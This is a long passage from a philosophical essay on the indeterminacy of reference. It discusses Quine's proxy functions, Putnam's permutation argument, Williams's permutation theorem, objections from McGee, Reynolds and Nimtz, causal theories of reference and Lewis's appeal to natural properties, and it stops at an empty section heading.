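So far we have shown only that proxy functions preserve truth values. An interpretation must also give each sentence the right truth conditions, so it has to preserve truth values in worlds where the facts are different. Nimtz therefore extends the rules to every situation. Each name designates the proxy of what it originally designated in that situation, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it originally applied to there. The same proof then applies in each world.

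In a world where Flop has lost all his fur, for instance, "furry" is true only of Tig under the original interpretation, so under the new one it is true only of Tig's proxy, the stone. "Flop" names the cat under the new interpretation, so "Flop is furry" is still false in that world.

Quine's best-known proxies are cosmic complements. The cosmic complement of an object is the whole physical universe except that object. Different objects have different complements, so the function is one-to-one. Take a cat named Tabitha. Under the reinterpretation, "Tabitha" names everything in the universe except the cat, and "is asleep" is true of the complements of sleeping things. "Tabitha is asleep" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where the cat is asleep. The cat's complement contains galaxies, but this doesn't affect the truth of any sentence, because the extension of "contains galaxies" changes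 too.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave another well-known example in 1981, using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" differently in different worlds:

- Where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. The sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree.
- Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats as usual, and the sentence is again true.
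- Where no cat is on a mat, Putnam brings in quarks, and the sentence is false because nothing sits on a quark.

So the sentence is true in the same worlds as before, although in worlds like ours it is about cherries. Putnam could keep the usual meaning of "on" because he was dealing with a single sentence. "A cat is asleep" would be false in worlds like ours under this reinterpretation, since cherries don't sleep. To keep every sentence true in the same worlds as before, we have to reinterpret all the predicates together, and Putnam also proved that this is possible in general.

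According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, an index entry on this family of arguments, Putnam saw radical indeterminacy as an absurd result that counted against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world consists of a fixed stock of mind-independent objects to which our words correspond. He did not conclude that our words have no definite reference.

### Naming what is not there

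The extension to other worlds is difficult when different things exist in different worlds. The American philosopher Vann McGee raised this problem, although he agrees with Quine that reference is inscrutable and argues for it in *Inscrutability and its Discontents* (McGee 2005). He objects only to using permutations to show this once a language contains words like "possibly". His objection, which Williams sets out, is a dilemma.

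Suppose *f* sends Flop to Tig, and that in some possible world Flop exists but Tig was never born. One option is to use the same permutation, over all possible objects, in every world. "Flop" then names Tig even in the world without Tig. Since "Flop exists" has to be true in that world, "exists" must be true there of a cat that doesn't exist there, and the meaning of "there is" must change to match. If that world were the actual one, an ordinary English name would refer to something that does not exist.

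The other option is to permute the objects of each world among themselves. "Flop" then names Tig in our world and must name something else, perhaps Rock, in the world without Tig. Most philosophers hold that names are rigid, meaning that a name picks out the same thing in every world we use it to talk about, but on this option "Flop" is not rigid. Putnam's formal proof also makes some names non-rigid. As Reynolds describes it for the London example, *f* sends London to Everest in worlds where London, Everest and the moon all exist, and moves nothing in any other world, so "London" names a mountain in some worlds and a city in others.

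Williams accepts the dilemma but denies that either option is fatal. The evidence that names are rigid consists mostly of the truth conditions of sentences such as "Aristotle could have died at birth", and the new interpretation preserves those truth conditions. On naming what does not exist, Williams points out that we talk about Beethoven, who no longer exists, and sees no reason to treat worlds differently from times. Beethoven, unlike a merely possible cat, had effects that reach us, but this difference matters only if reference requires a causal connection, and the permutation argument assumes that it does not. Some philosophers avoid the dilemma by holding that everything exists in every world, if only in some abstract form.

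Some proxy functions avoid the dilemma, because McGee's reasoning applies only when an object could exist without its proxy. Quine sometimes replaced a cat with the set whose only member is that cat. On the usual view of sets, this set exists in exactly the worlds where the cat does. "Tabitha" could therefore name the set in all of those worlds, which would make the name rigid.

McGee also found a more technical problem with permuting each world separately. Suppose the permutation for our world maps a man called Peter to himself, while the permutation for some other world maps a raspberry to Peter. "Is a raspberry" is then true of Peter in that other world. In the usual logic of possibility, a variable stands for the same object in every world. The "something" in "There is something that is Peter and is possibly a raspberry" is therefore Peter in both worlds, and the sentence comes out true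 when it should be false.

Williams replies that we can fix this by treating variables as we treat names. In each world, a variable should pick out the proxy that this world's permutation assigns to its object. In the other world, the variable then picks out Peter's proxy instead of Peter. That proxy is not in the new extension of "raspberry", because Peter was never a raspberry, so the sentence is false again. The earlier proof already reassigned variables this way, but for one world at a time.

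### A proof for richer languages

English also contains adverbs, tenses and much else that the first proof did not cover. Williams proves the result for a very broad class of languages that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1970. These languages have two basic categories of expression, names and sentences. Every other category is defined by what its expressions combine with and what they form. "Runs" combines with a name to form a sentence, and "fast" combines with a verb like "runs" to form the longer verb "runs fast".

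The semantic value of a sentence is a function that gives true or false for each circumstance, where a circumstance includes a world, a time, a place and so on. The value of a name is a function that gives an object for each circumstance. The value of any other expression is a function from the values of the expressions it combines with to the value of the result. For example, applying the value of "fast" to the value of "runs" gives the value of "runs fast".

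Given a permutation of the objects, Williams defines the image of each value as follows:

- The image of a sentence's value is that same value.
- The image of a name's value gives, in each circumstance, the proxy of the object that the name used to pick out.
- If the value of any other expression takes *r* to *s*, its image takes the image of *r* to the image of *s*.

The new interpretation gives every expression the image of its old value. Sentences keep their truth conditions because the first clause stipulates it. We still have to prove that the new value of each whole expression comes from the new values of its parts, as it must in any proper interpretation. The third clause ensures this. The old value of "fast" took the old value of "runs" to the old value of "runs fast", so the new value of "fast" takes the new value of "runs" to the new value of "runs fast". The same holds for every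 combination.

Williams's rival interpretations for histories, stages and dots covered a fragment of English without the verb "want". The permutation theorem extends to "want" if what someone wants can be represented by the worlds in which she gets it. "The gardener wants there to be a rabbit in the garden" is then true in the same circumstances under either interpretation.

The theorem depends on how finely we distinguish truth conditions. Some philosophers, such as Scott Soames, hold that a sentence expresses a structured proposition, which has objects among its parts. On this view, "London is foggy" expresses a proposition that contains London. An interpretation that replaces London with Everest changes the proposition, even though the sentence is still true in the same worlds. Williams acknowledges that the permutation proof does not carry over to structured propositions, but thinks this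 only moves the problem, because we would then have to explain what makes the sentence express the proposition containing London and not the one containing Everest.

### Elephants, ants and electrons

Critics argued in 2022 that the proxy argument has no precise formal statement. They imagine one theory about elephants, with the claim that elephants never fly, and another about ants, with the claim that an ant may be a queen, a worker or a larva. The two theories have different predicates and axioms, so we cannot turn the elephant theory into a theory about ants by matching them word for word. We first have to introduce new predicates, such as one that is true of an ant when the ant is the proxy of an elephant. The critics say that this makes three theories, where Quine's account mentioned only two, and that he should have used the logician Alfred Tarski's exact account of how to interpret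 one theory within another.

The complaint is fair to Quine's exposition. He said that a proxy function must be explicit, meaning that whenever we can specify an object we can also specify its proxy. This requires a background language that covers both elephants and ants, and he never set one out in detail. But the second rule produces the extra predicates, so the critics have in effect carried out the construction themselves. It requires enough ants to serve as proxies, but not an existing theory of ants. The argument itself is precise. Nelson (1997), in *Proxy functions, truth and reference*, holds that Tarski's definition of truth provides its exact formulation. That definition determines whether a sentence is true from the objects that its parts are true of, as the induction above does. Williams's theorem is just as exact.

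The critics' other objection is that exchanging objects would have observable consequences. Electrons, for example, produce diffraction patterns, and nobody expects elephants to. The critics add that proxies would have properties that quantum mechanics does not describe, and that experiments have produced evidence against many theories with such hidden properties.

This objection rests on confusing a change in what words refer to with a change in the things themselves. If "electron" applied to elephants, "diffracts" would apply to the proxies of whatever diffracts, and the sentence "Electrons diffract" would still be true because of what electrons do in the laboratory. Nobody would expect elephants to diffract. A permutation adds no objects to the world and gives existing objects no new properties, so no experiment could count against it.

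## From preserved truth to no fact about reference

The permutation theorem shows that many ways of assigning objects to words give every sentence the same truth conditions. It does not show that all of these assignments are correct. Someone can accept the proof and still hold that "London" refers to London and that the other interpretations merely imitate the right one. To reach Quine's thesis we need a further premise, and Williams sets out the argument in three steps:

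1. An interpretation is correct if it gives whole sentences the right truth conditions. If two interpretations both do so, no fact makes one of them right and the other wrong.
2. Many interpretations that assign different objects to the same words give whole sentences the right truth conditions.
3. So no fact settles which objects the words refer to.

Step 2 is the theorem, so the dispute is over step 1, which we can call the sentence test. On this test, the data for an interpretation concern whole sentences, and an interpretation only has to fit the data. One could accept the first claim but reject the second, for example by requiring that the interpretation also be simple. The counterpart for preferences is that an account of what an agent values only has to fit how she ranks worlds and what she does.

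Williams argues that the proof can start from an ordinary interpretation, on which "Flop" names Flop, without assuming that this interpretation is the right one. The proof shows that if an interpretation passes the sentence test, so does every permuted version of it. The argument then needs only the assumption that at least one interpretation passes.

### Why sentences come first

Quine, Davidson and Putnam each accepted some form of the sentence test. It rests on the idea that people use whole sentences to say how things are, so the connection between language and the world shows up in which sentences they accept and when.

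Quine held that experience prompts us to accept or reject sentences, and that words connect with the world through the sentences they occur in. *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences* (Greimann, 2021) explains why he thought pointing could not connect the word "dog" directly with dogs. Someone who teaches the word by pointing at a dog uses a sentence, such as "This is a dog". The pupil learns when to accept the sentence, which leaves open whether "dog" applies to the animal or to the region of space and time it occupies.

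Davidson came to the sentence test because he doubted the main alternative, which he called the building-block approach. On that approach, we first explain what makes a name refer to an object, perhaps a causal connection, and then use reference to explain the truth of sentences. Williams (2012) reports in *Davidson on reference* that Davidson conceded this would work if anyone could explain reference in non-linguistic terms, but did not think anyone could. Williams sympathises, because it is hard enough to find a suitable causal relation for the names of ordinary objects, and the approach also has to cover numbers, unobservable things, and words like "every". Davidson's interpreter instead observes when people hold sentences true, works out a truth condition for each sentence, and looks for a theory of the words that yields those conditions.

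Putnam considered a version of the sentence test that requires an interpretation under which the sentences that ideal speakers would accept are true. A permuted interpretation preserves their truth, so even a complete list of them could not rule it out. As we saw, Putnam thought this result absurd and blamed metaphysical realism, but others may blame the test. *Eligibility and inscrutability* (Williams 2007) holds that it is untenable to claim that nothing settles what individual words refer to, so the permutation argument threatens to refute any theory of meaning that implies this claim.

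### London, Mount Everest and the translator's evidence

Reynolds objects to Quine's version of the argument, in which the evidence for an interpretation is the evidence a translator has. As Reynolds reconstructs it, all evidence about reference is evidence about translation, so if a translation based on proxies is as well supported as the ordinary one, no evidence favours the ordinary referents. Reynolds denies that the two translations are equally well supported.

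Suppose the proxy function sends London to Mount Everest. "London is foggy" then becomes "The proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy". Now imagine that you can see fog all over London but get convincing evidence that Mount Everest never existed. You would still accept "London is foggy", but not the proxy translation, because you would think London had no proxy. It does not matter that the evidence about Everest is misleading. Quine's translator has to match sentences that people would accept in the same circumstances, and here they would accept the original but not the translation.

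Reynolds considers several amendments. Putnam's function maps London to itself in worlds without Everest, so the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, but someone who had stopped believing in Everest would no longer believe that they were. Replacing names with descriptions, as Quine liked to do, does not help either, because the same person would also deny that anything fits the description "proxy of London".

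Another option is to choose a proxy whose existence nobody could come to doubt, such as the number 1. But Quine thought that experience could in principle lead us to revise even mathematics, and some philosophers have argued that there are no numbers. Even if the amendment worked, it would support a much weaker conclusion, that "London" refers either to London or to something whose existence no experience could properly make us doubt.

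A more promising amendment defines London's proxy as Mount Everest if Everest exists, and as London otherwise. A translator who stopped believing that Everest exists would then conclude that London was its own proxy, and would still accept the translation. Reynolds grants for the sake of argument that some device like this works.

He then points out that from "London is foggy" people infer that something is London and that something is foggy. From the proxy translation they also infer that something is the proxy of London. The translation therefore has logical connections that the original lacks, although Quine had claimed that the connections between sentences stay the same.

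The philosopher Alexander George suggested in reply that the same extra inferences would appear if every object were its own proxy, in which case "London" would refer to London as usual. The inferences therefore seem to have nothing to do with reference. Reynolds answers that they still block Quine's argument, which moved from equally good translations to equally good assignments of referents. To repair it, Quine would have to separate the evidence about reference from the rest of the evidence about translation. That is awkward for him because he thinks the sentence is the smallest unit directly connected to the evidence.

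Reynolds has found a real gap in Quine's version, but the three-step argument doesn't rely on translation. It compares interpretations by the worlds in which they make sentences true, and misleading evidence about Everest changes only what people believe. A critic could insist that an interpretation must also state truth conditions in the right words, saying that "London is foggy" is true if London is foggy, without mentioning proxies. Williams shows why this may not settle the matter. If speakers accept "London is foggy" when London is foggy, they also accept it when the proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy. An interpreter who takes the first regularity as data will reach the ordinary interpretation, while one who takes the second will reach the permuted one. The critic therefore has to explain why interpreters should use the first regularity.

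### Davidson and the use of reference

Davidson accepted that nothing settles what words refer to, but he kept the concept of reference because he needed it to explain how people with finite minds can understand an unlimited number of sentences.

Take a language with ten names, ten predicates such as "runs", and the words "not" and "and". Its names and predicates form 100 simple sentences. A learner could memorise a truth condition for each of these, plus a rule each for "not" and "and", which makes 102 items. Or she could learn what each name refers to, what each predicate is true of, and the same two rules, which makes 22. Each new name would then give her ten more simple sentences. If the language also has "something", memorising sentences no longer works even in principle, because a thing with no name may make "Something runs" true.

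A permuted list of 22 items would serve this purpose just as well. Davidson therefore called reference "a theoretical construct, whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences".

Williams thinks this makes the indeterminacy easier to live with. Reference seems to explain nothing except truth conditions, so changing our view of it would affect little else. Atoms, by contrast, were posited to explain heat but also explained Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Reference may sometimes explain more than truth conditions. For example, someone might assign seats at a meeting by pointing to one chair after another and saying "the boss", then "Ada". She utters no sentence, yet her listeners learn who sits where, apparently because of what the words refer to. Linguists disagree about whether such remarks are short for sentences like "Ada sits here".

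Davidson also had to explain how two theories can both be acceptable when one says that "London" refers to London and the other says that it refers to Everest. He answered that they describe different languages, and that what we call English is a cluster of languages whose sentences have the same truth conditions but whose words have different referents. Williams asks what makes "London" refer to London in one of these languages and to Everest in another, given that the facts about the speakers are the same. If we define each language by the theory that describes it, every theory is correct by definition and the interpreter's evidence becomes irrelevant.

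He suggests that Davidson would have done better to treat the theories as tools, which can both be useful even if they contradict each other, just as two contradictory bedtime stories may both send a child to sleep. But this is hard to reconcile with how speakers seem to use beliefs about reference. If the person assigning seats wrongly believes that the chairperson is called Ada, that belief explains why it was sensible for her to say "Ada" while pointing at the chairperson's seat. If she thinks that no fact settles whom "Ada" refers to, it is odd for her to hold the belief. Pretending to hold it may not be enough, since, as Williams notes, pretending that a toy cup contains tea does not by itself give anyone a reason to sip from it.

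### Quine's structuralism

Quine held that we can say what a word refers to only by translating it into a background language, whose reference we don't question for the moment. If we translate "Fido" as "Fido", it refers to a dog. If we translate it as "the region of space and time that Fido occupies", it refers to a region. Quine thought there was no further question about which of these "Fido" refers to apart from any translation.

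Quine later developed this into what he called global structuralism, which he summed up as "Save the structure and you save all". Greimann traces the idea to arithmetic. Frege defined the number 5 as the set of all sets with five members, while the mathematician John von Neumann defined it as the set of the five numbers from 0 to 4. These are different sets, but the same arithmetical statements are true under either definition. They would be true even if 5 were Julius Caesar, as long as we reinterpreted the rest of arithmetic to match. Only the place of 5 in the series of numbers matters. Quine extended this to every theory, including theories about dogs.

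This is hard to reconcile with the doctrine of ontological commitment, which Quine had held since 1948. According to that doctrine, a theory commits us to whatever objects its variables must stand for if the theory is to be true. "There is an *x* such that *x* is a dog" commits us to dogs. The choice of objects therefore affects whether a theory is true. Greimann imagines that only concrete things like dogs exist, and that there are no regions of space and time. "There are dogs" would then be true, but it would be false if we reinterpreted it as a sentence about regions.

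Quine rejected the view that rival accounts of what exists are all true, calling it "a confusion of truth with evidential support". The evidence does not favour one choice of objects over another, but we always speak from within some theory and take its objects to be real, as Quine continued to do with physical objects.

Greimann tries to reconcile the two views. He takes global structuralism to mean that we can always restate a theory so that its truth no longer requires the original objects, but he argues that Quine's restatements do not achieve this. "Someone is married" mentions only one person, but its truth also requires a spouse. In the same way, "Fido is a dog" still requires a dog when we restate it as the claim that a certain region is of the dog-occupied kind.

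One could say instead that there are some things or other that play the roles of Fido, dogs and everything else in the theory. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey devised restatements like this, and they could be true even if only sets existed. But they don't commit us to any particular kind of object, so Greimann thinks they don't fit Quine's doctrine of commitment either.

Greimann's criticism counts against the claim that science could do without dogs, but the indeterminacy of reference does not depend on that claim. A permutation removes nothing from the world, so the dog and the region can both exist even if nothing settles which of them "Fido" names.

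### When words change their reference during an argument

The most obvious objection is that this is incredible. If the sentence test is right, then when you hold up a red ball, poke it and say "That red ball is shiny", no fact rules out that you are talking about the Taj Mahal. Williams doesn't think that disbelief alone refutes the view. A simple account of how language gets its meaning might be worth some surprising results, and we could still say "'London' refers to London" in an everyday, non-theoretical sense. His own objection is that the extreme indeterminacy produced by permutations would undermine reasoning.

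On one permuted interpretation, "London" refers to Everest, and on another it refers to the moon. Both give every sentence the right truth conditions. A third interpretation follows the first for everything people say before noon today and the second for everything they say afterwards. It also gives every sentence the right truth conditions, whenever people say it, so it passes the sentence test too. But on this interpretation, "London" changes its referent at noon. We cannot reject it just for that, because every theory of English must allow for words like "I" and "now", whose referents depend on who uses them and when. So there is no fact about whether "London" refers to the same thing this afternoon as it did this morning.

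This goes further than saying that nothing settles what "London" refers to at either time. Even if nothing settles whether it names Everest or the moon, it definitely does not name both at once. A similar constraint might have linked its referents at different times, but the spliced interpretation shows that the sentence test does not link them.

Williams thinks this matters because inference takes time. "It is five o'clock, so it is five o'clock" has as safe a form as any argument, yet it leads from truth to falsehood if an hour passes before the conclusion. The philosopher David Kaplan dealt with such cases by calling a form of argument valid if, in any single context, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. But the premises and conclusion of an actual argument occur in different contexts. Williams therefore proposes that an actual inference is logically good only if its form is valid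 and its words keep the same reference throughout. If extreme indeterminacy is true, it is never a fact that they do, so no actual inference is definitely good. Since some inferences clearly are, he rejects extreme indeterminacy.

The milder indeterminacy between rabbits and rabbit stages may escape this objection, because whatever prevents "rabbit" from applying to mountains might also prevent it from switching between rabbits and stages at noon. Williams says we would have to check this for each theory of reference.

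Williams also answers attempts to avoid the problem. The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested that we look at lasting beliefs rather than separate acts of judgement. A person can believe the premises and the conclusion at the same time, so the context need not change. Williams replies that we also evaluate spoken and written arguments, and that reference might depend on a word's position in a sentence as well as on the time. He invents the word "blig", which refers to the main connective of the sentence it occurs in, or to the Taj Mahal if there is none. "Blig is the Taj Mahal" is therefore true, but joining it to itself with "and" produces a falsehood, because "blig" then refers to "and". Someone who inferred the second sentence from the first would have inferred a falsehood from a truth, even if they believed both at the same moment.

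Williamson and John Campbell also discussed assessing a whole argument as if it took place in one context. Williams objects that, by this standard, someone could say "This very second is an even number of seconds after midnight" and validly infer the same sentence a second later. A more radical response draws on Gilbert Harman, who questioned whether logical validity has any special bearing on how people should reason. Williams finds that wildly implausible.

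A better reply for the defender of indeterminacy is that valid arguments stay reliable as long as sentences keep their truth conditions, even if words change what they refer to. "It is five o'clock" causes trouble because the whole sentence is true at one time and false at another, and the spliced interpretation introduces no changes of that kind. Suppose someone says before noon that every rabbit is a mammal and that Flop is a rabbit, and concludes after noon that Flop is a mammal. If the premises are true, "Flop is a mammal" was already true before noon, because the form of the argument is valid. The sentence has the same truth conditions after noon, so it is still true then, even though "Flop" now names something else. When Williams explains how stable words make valid forms reliable, he uses their stability only to show that the conclusion keeps its truth conditions, which the spliced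 interpretation guarantees without stable words.

The change also could not come in the middle of a sentence. If it came halfway through "Flop is a rabbit", "Flop" might name the rabbit while "rabbit" applied only to the cat, and the sentence would be false. An interpretation that allowed this would fail the sentence test, so the permitted changes come between sentences, where they cannot lead anyone from truth to falsehood.

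Williams could insist that, besides this guarantee, good reasoning requires the reasoner to keep talking about the same things. That is plausible, but followers of Davidson will say that beyond the truth conditions of the sentences, there is no fact about which things those are. The objection would then have little more force against them than the red ball case did. Anyone who wants to show that "London" refers to London would do better to challenge the sentence test itself.

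## Use, causation, naturalness and simplicity as limits on reinterpretation

The sentence test admits every permuted interpretation because it applies only to whole sentences. To rule any of them out, we need a further requirement on what words can refer to. Philosophers have proposed that referents must fit the details of how people use words, be causally related to that use in the right way, or be natural rather than contrived, or that the interpretation as a whole must be simple.

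### Tigers, shadows and surfaces

Nimtz accepts Quine's premise that only facts about linguistic behaviour determine what words refer to. He argues that most proxy functions still fail, because a list of the situations in which each sentence is true does not capture all of that behaviour.

Nimtz begins with situations, the small environments that speakers can take in. "It's raining" depends on the speaker's situation, while "Tigers are carnivores" does not, and this difference shows in behaviour. Someone who says it is raining will stop saying so when the rain stops, but no such change in her surroundings would make her take back the remark about tigers. Numbers are not in anybody's situation, so Nimtz argues that if a proxy function replaced every physical object with a sequence of numbers, no utterance would be tied to the situation in which the speaker makes it. He concludes that a proxy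 must always occur in the same situations as the object it replaces.

Use often depends on a particular place within the situation. If a tiger creeps up behind you, you are unlikely to say yes when someone asks "A tiger?" A hiker who shouts "A tiger!" and runs is reacting to the region the tiger fills, not to the whole hillside. So a proxy must also lie within the space its original takes up, or the original within the space the proxy takes up.

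These two requirements would still let "tiger" apply to one tiger's left whisker, the tip of another's nose and a third's centre of gravity. Nimtz therefore also requires things of one kind to have proxies of one kind. If a speaker sees two similar tigers and behaves the same way towards both, nothing in her behaviour suggests that she is talking about a nose in one case and a whisker in the other. On Quine's premise, meanings do not differ unless the difference shows in behaviour. People also learn "tiger" by generalising from examples, and nothing in the examples would lead a child from noses to centres of gravity. The requirement also applies across possible worlds, so it excludes Putnam's reinterpretation, on which "cat" applies to cherries in some worlds and to cats in others.

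Quine and Davidson both hold that things around us cause our most basic verbal responses. If an object can cause such responses, its proxy must also be able to. A tiger can startle a hiker, but its centre of gravity, a point that physicists calculate, cannot.

| Proposed proxy for a tiger | First requirement it fails |
|---|---|
| a sequence of numbers | same situation |
| everything in the universe except the tiger | same situation |
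| the tiger's shadow | same place |
| a whisker for one tiger, a nose for another | one kind |
| the tiger's centre of gravity | able to act as a cause |
| the tiger's surface or texture | none, if we distinguish causes coarsely |

The last row depends on a dispute about causes. When a tiger startles a hiker, so does its striped surface. If these are two causes, we can ask which one fixes the reference of "tiger". If they are one cause under two descriptions, the causal requirement cannot separate them. Quine and Davidson both distinguish causes coarsely, so their followers have to accept surfaces and textures as possible referents. Nimtz thinks this matters little, because at worst "tiger" refers to tigers or to their surfaces or to their textures. Reference is then blurred, but the word still does not refer to something as unrelated as Mount Everest.

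His argument does not cover rabbit stages, because a proxy function maps each rabbit to one object and a rabbit has many stages. But none of the four requirements seems to count against rabbit stages, since a stage is where the rabbit is, the stages are all of one kind, and they can cause people to speak.

A follower of Quine can also resist the first step. Under the numerical interpretation, "It's raining" has the same truth conditions as before, so it still becomes false when the rain stops, and the speaker still stops saying it then. The behaviour that ties the sentence to the weather is the same under both interpretations, so Nimtz has no case like the one Reynolds described, in which a speaker would accept one sentence and reject its proxy translation. Nimtz needs the premise that if a sentence depends on a situation, its words refer to things in that situation. This is plausible, but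 it is a claim about how reference works, and behaviour alone does not establish it.

### Causes, and the word "cause"

A causal theory of reference would support that premise. Its defenders, including Michael Devitt and Hartry Field, take the building-block approach that Davidson rejected and identify reference with a causal relation between words and objects. Williams notes that Field proposed this explicitly in 1972. In the usual story about names, somebody names a thing in its presence and other people pick up the name from her, so a causal chain connects the thing to everyone who later uses the name.

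On a theory like this, "London" cannot refer to Mount Everest or to a number. "Tabitha" also cannot refer to the set whose only member is the cat Tabitha, at least if sets have no effects.

A causal theory of reference cannot easily exclude cosmic complements. Tabitha's cosmic complement, which is everything in the universe except Tabitha, includes the lamp that lights her and the person looking at her, so it also helps cause people to say "Tabitha". The causal theorist has to specify which of a word's many causes the word refers to.

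The same difficulty arises with rabbits, because their stages and parts also help cause what people say about them. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, after the Latin for "as", because when someone names a rabbit in front of her, we have to say whether she named it as a rabbit or as a stage. Williams takes the gavagai argument to draw on the same issue. If we say that she was thinking "that animal" when she chose the name, we still have to explain why her thought was about animals and not their stages. More generally, according to Nimtz, causes probably fix reference only together with other factors, perhaps including the speaker's beliefs, and those factors may reintroduce indeterminacy.

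Putnam had a more radical reply, which would stop the causal theory from excluding anything. Let the proxy function send London to Everest and leave all words and utterances where they are. The causal theorist says:

"London" refers to the thing that causes people to use the word "London".

Putnam treats the causal theorist's claim as one more sentence, to be added to everything else we believe and interpreted along with it. By the permutation theorem, the sentence stays true when we reinterpret all its words together. "Causes" is now true of the proxies of causes and effects. The city causes people to use "London", so Everest, the city's proxy, bears the new relation to those uses. "Refers to" changes in the same way and relates "London" to Everest. The causal theorist's sentence is therefore true on an interpretation she meant to exclude. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" argument,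 because it treats every proposed limit on interpretation as just more theory to be interpreted.

Lewis answered it in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), and Williams cites his answer as the model. The causal theorist requires that the referent of "London" actually cause people to use the word, not merely that the sentence about causes come out true. Everest bears some relation to those uses, and one can call that relation "causing", but it is not the relation she requires. In the same way, if a club admits only people over two metres tall, a short man cannot get in by using "metre" for a smaller length.

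Putnam could ask what makes the causal theorist's word "cause" refer to causation. If her theory is true, causal relations do, as they do for her other words. They can do this before anyone has described them, just as people digested food before there were physiologists. Nimtz reports that Putnam also argues that we can understand "causation" as meaning explanation, and that causal relations therefore could not exclude any proxy function. This would help him only if what explains an utterance depended on how we interpret it.

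Lewis's answer seems right, but it does not show that the causal theory is true. Nobody can refute a proposed limit on reference by reinterpreting the words that state it, and Williams agrees that attempts to extend the permutation argument to causal theories fail. Lewis himself did not rely on the causal theory. He thought some things are better suited than others to be referents, whatever their effects on us.

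### Natural properties

Lewis called a property natural to the degree that it marks a real similarity. Being green is more natural than being green until some date and blue afterwards, because green things resemble one another and things that share the second property need not. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as the spin of a particle. Any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of these. In papers from 1983 and 1984, Lewis proposed that an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if the properties it assigns to predicates are more natural. He credited the idea to G. H. Merrill.

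Williams shows that this follows from Lewis's view of scientific laws. Two theories might both fit all the facts, though one has an extra law about what atoms do when they travel faster than light. No atom ever does, so the facts cannot determine whether the extra law holds. Lewis replied that the true laws are those of the theory that best combines simplicity, strength and fit with the facts. The extra law makes its theory less simple and adds nothing useful, so it is not a law.

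But we can make the more complicated theory look simple by introducing a predicate "P" that is true of things just when the whole theory holds. The theory then has one very short axiom, "Something is P". Lewis blocked this trick by requiring that we write out each theory in terms that stand for perfectly natural properties before we measure its length. Written out this way, "Something is P" is at least as long as the theory it replaced.

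The same measure applies to interpretations. Suppose the shortest definition of running, in terms from physics, takes *n* symbols. Under a permuted interpretation, "runs" is true of the proxies of runners. The only general way to specify those proxies is to apply the proxy function to the definition of running, which takes at least *n* + 1 symbols. The permuted interpretation is therefore usually longer, and on Lewis's view that makes it wrong.

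This is not guaranteed, since some permuted extension might have a short definition of its own. It may also matter whether the permutation is an automorphism. If we swap *i* and −*i*, the two square roots of −1, and every other complex number with its mirror image, all facts about addition and multiplication stay the same. The naturalness of those operations therefore cannot favour one root over the other. A universe that repeated itself exactly would raise a similar problem for ordinary things. Williams is not worried by these cases, since some indeterminacy in a remote part of mathematics may be acceptable and our universe presumably does not repeat itself exactly.

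His main objection is to one way of using naturalness, which he calls global descriptivism. On this view, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines making people's platitudes true with assigning natural referents to their terms. Suppose the platitudes are "There is a dog" and "There is something that is not a dog". We can make both true by letting the objects be the numbers 0 and 1 and letting "dog" apply only to 0. More generally, by a theorem of the logician Leon Henkin, if the platitudes are consistent with there being exactly *n* things, for some finite *n*, then they are true on some interpretation whose only objects are the first *n* numbers.

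For a whole language, the list of which predicates apply to which numbers would be immense, but its length does not depend on what matter consists of. The length of the ordinary interpretation does, because we have to define "rabbit" in terms of fundamental particles. Imagine a world exactly like ours down to the quarks, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, those of smaller ones still, and so on for some number of layers. Every layer makes the definition of "rabbit" longer. Suppose the list takes a billion symbols, while the ordinary definitions take a million and grow tenfold with each layer. With four extra layers, the definitions take ten billion symbols. The numerical interpretation is then shorter, so the ordinary one cannot be correct, even though the people in that world live and talk exactly as we do.

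Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean and sees no reason to be confident that ours is not one of them. One response is to allow natural properties at larger scales, so that the definition of "rabbit" need not start from particles. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, lists a response of this sort, called "macronaturalism", among three ways to make the view credible. The drawback is that we can no longer rely on physics to identify the natural properties.

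A causal requirement would rule out numbers more quickly, because numbers don't affect us. We would then need naturalness only to decide among things that do, and it would not obviously favor rabbits. Quine thought that a lasting thing consists of its momentary stages. If he was right, the shortest definition of a rabbit may refer to rabbit stages, which would make the stages more natural than the rabbits.

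Schwarz (2014) argues in *Against magnetism* that Lewis never held that naturalness directly helps to determine what words mean, and that Lewis's actual account of language gives good reasons to reject the idea. On that account, conventions fix the truth conditions of whole sentences. English speakers try to say "It's raining" only when it is raining, and each expects the others to do the same. They have no separate convention to mean London by "London". In an earlier draft, *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) points out that Lewis let a theorist assign anything to a word as long as the sentences got the right truth conditions. We could stipulate that the real interpretation is the one that assigns the most natural things, but Schwarz asks why we shouldn't instead choose the one that assigns the second-most natural things, or the least natural.

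He also thinks that global descriptivism is a very bad theory, with or without naturalness. People whose whole language was "It's raining", "It's snowing" and "The sun is shining" could tell each other about the weather perfectly well. But their total theory might be the single sentence "It's snowing", and global descriptivism would put almost no constraint on how to interpret it, except that it had to be true.

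Other readers of Lewis take the 1983 and 1984 papers at face value. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz defends his reading against them but admits that one of Lewis's later footnotes is hard to reconcile with it. In the discussion below the piece, a reader asks how Lewis's conventions settle that we are talking about dogs rather than their complements. Schwarz replies that the conventions settle only the truth conditions of sentences. So whichever reading is right, the convention-based account leaves Quine's question about words unanswered.

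Lewis did appeal to naturalness in his account of thought. In one of Schwarz's examples, Mary orders mushroom soup. Everything she does and perceives fits the hypothesis that she wants mushroom soup, but may also fit the hypothesis that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis would choose the first because soup is more natural. Schwarz doubts that we need naturalness even here, because we already assume that other people's basic desires are roughly like our own.

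The two desires in this example are satisfied in different worlds. If the soup stays soup in an empty kitchen, Mary gets what she wants on the first hypothesis but not on the second. So the example uses naturalness to choose between two rankings of worlds. Someone can accept that use and still have no reason to say that an agent values rabbits rather than their complements, when both descriptions produce the same ranking.

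### How many bits a permutation costs

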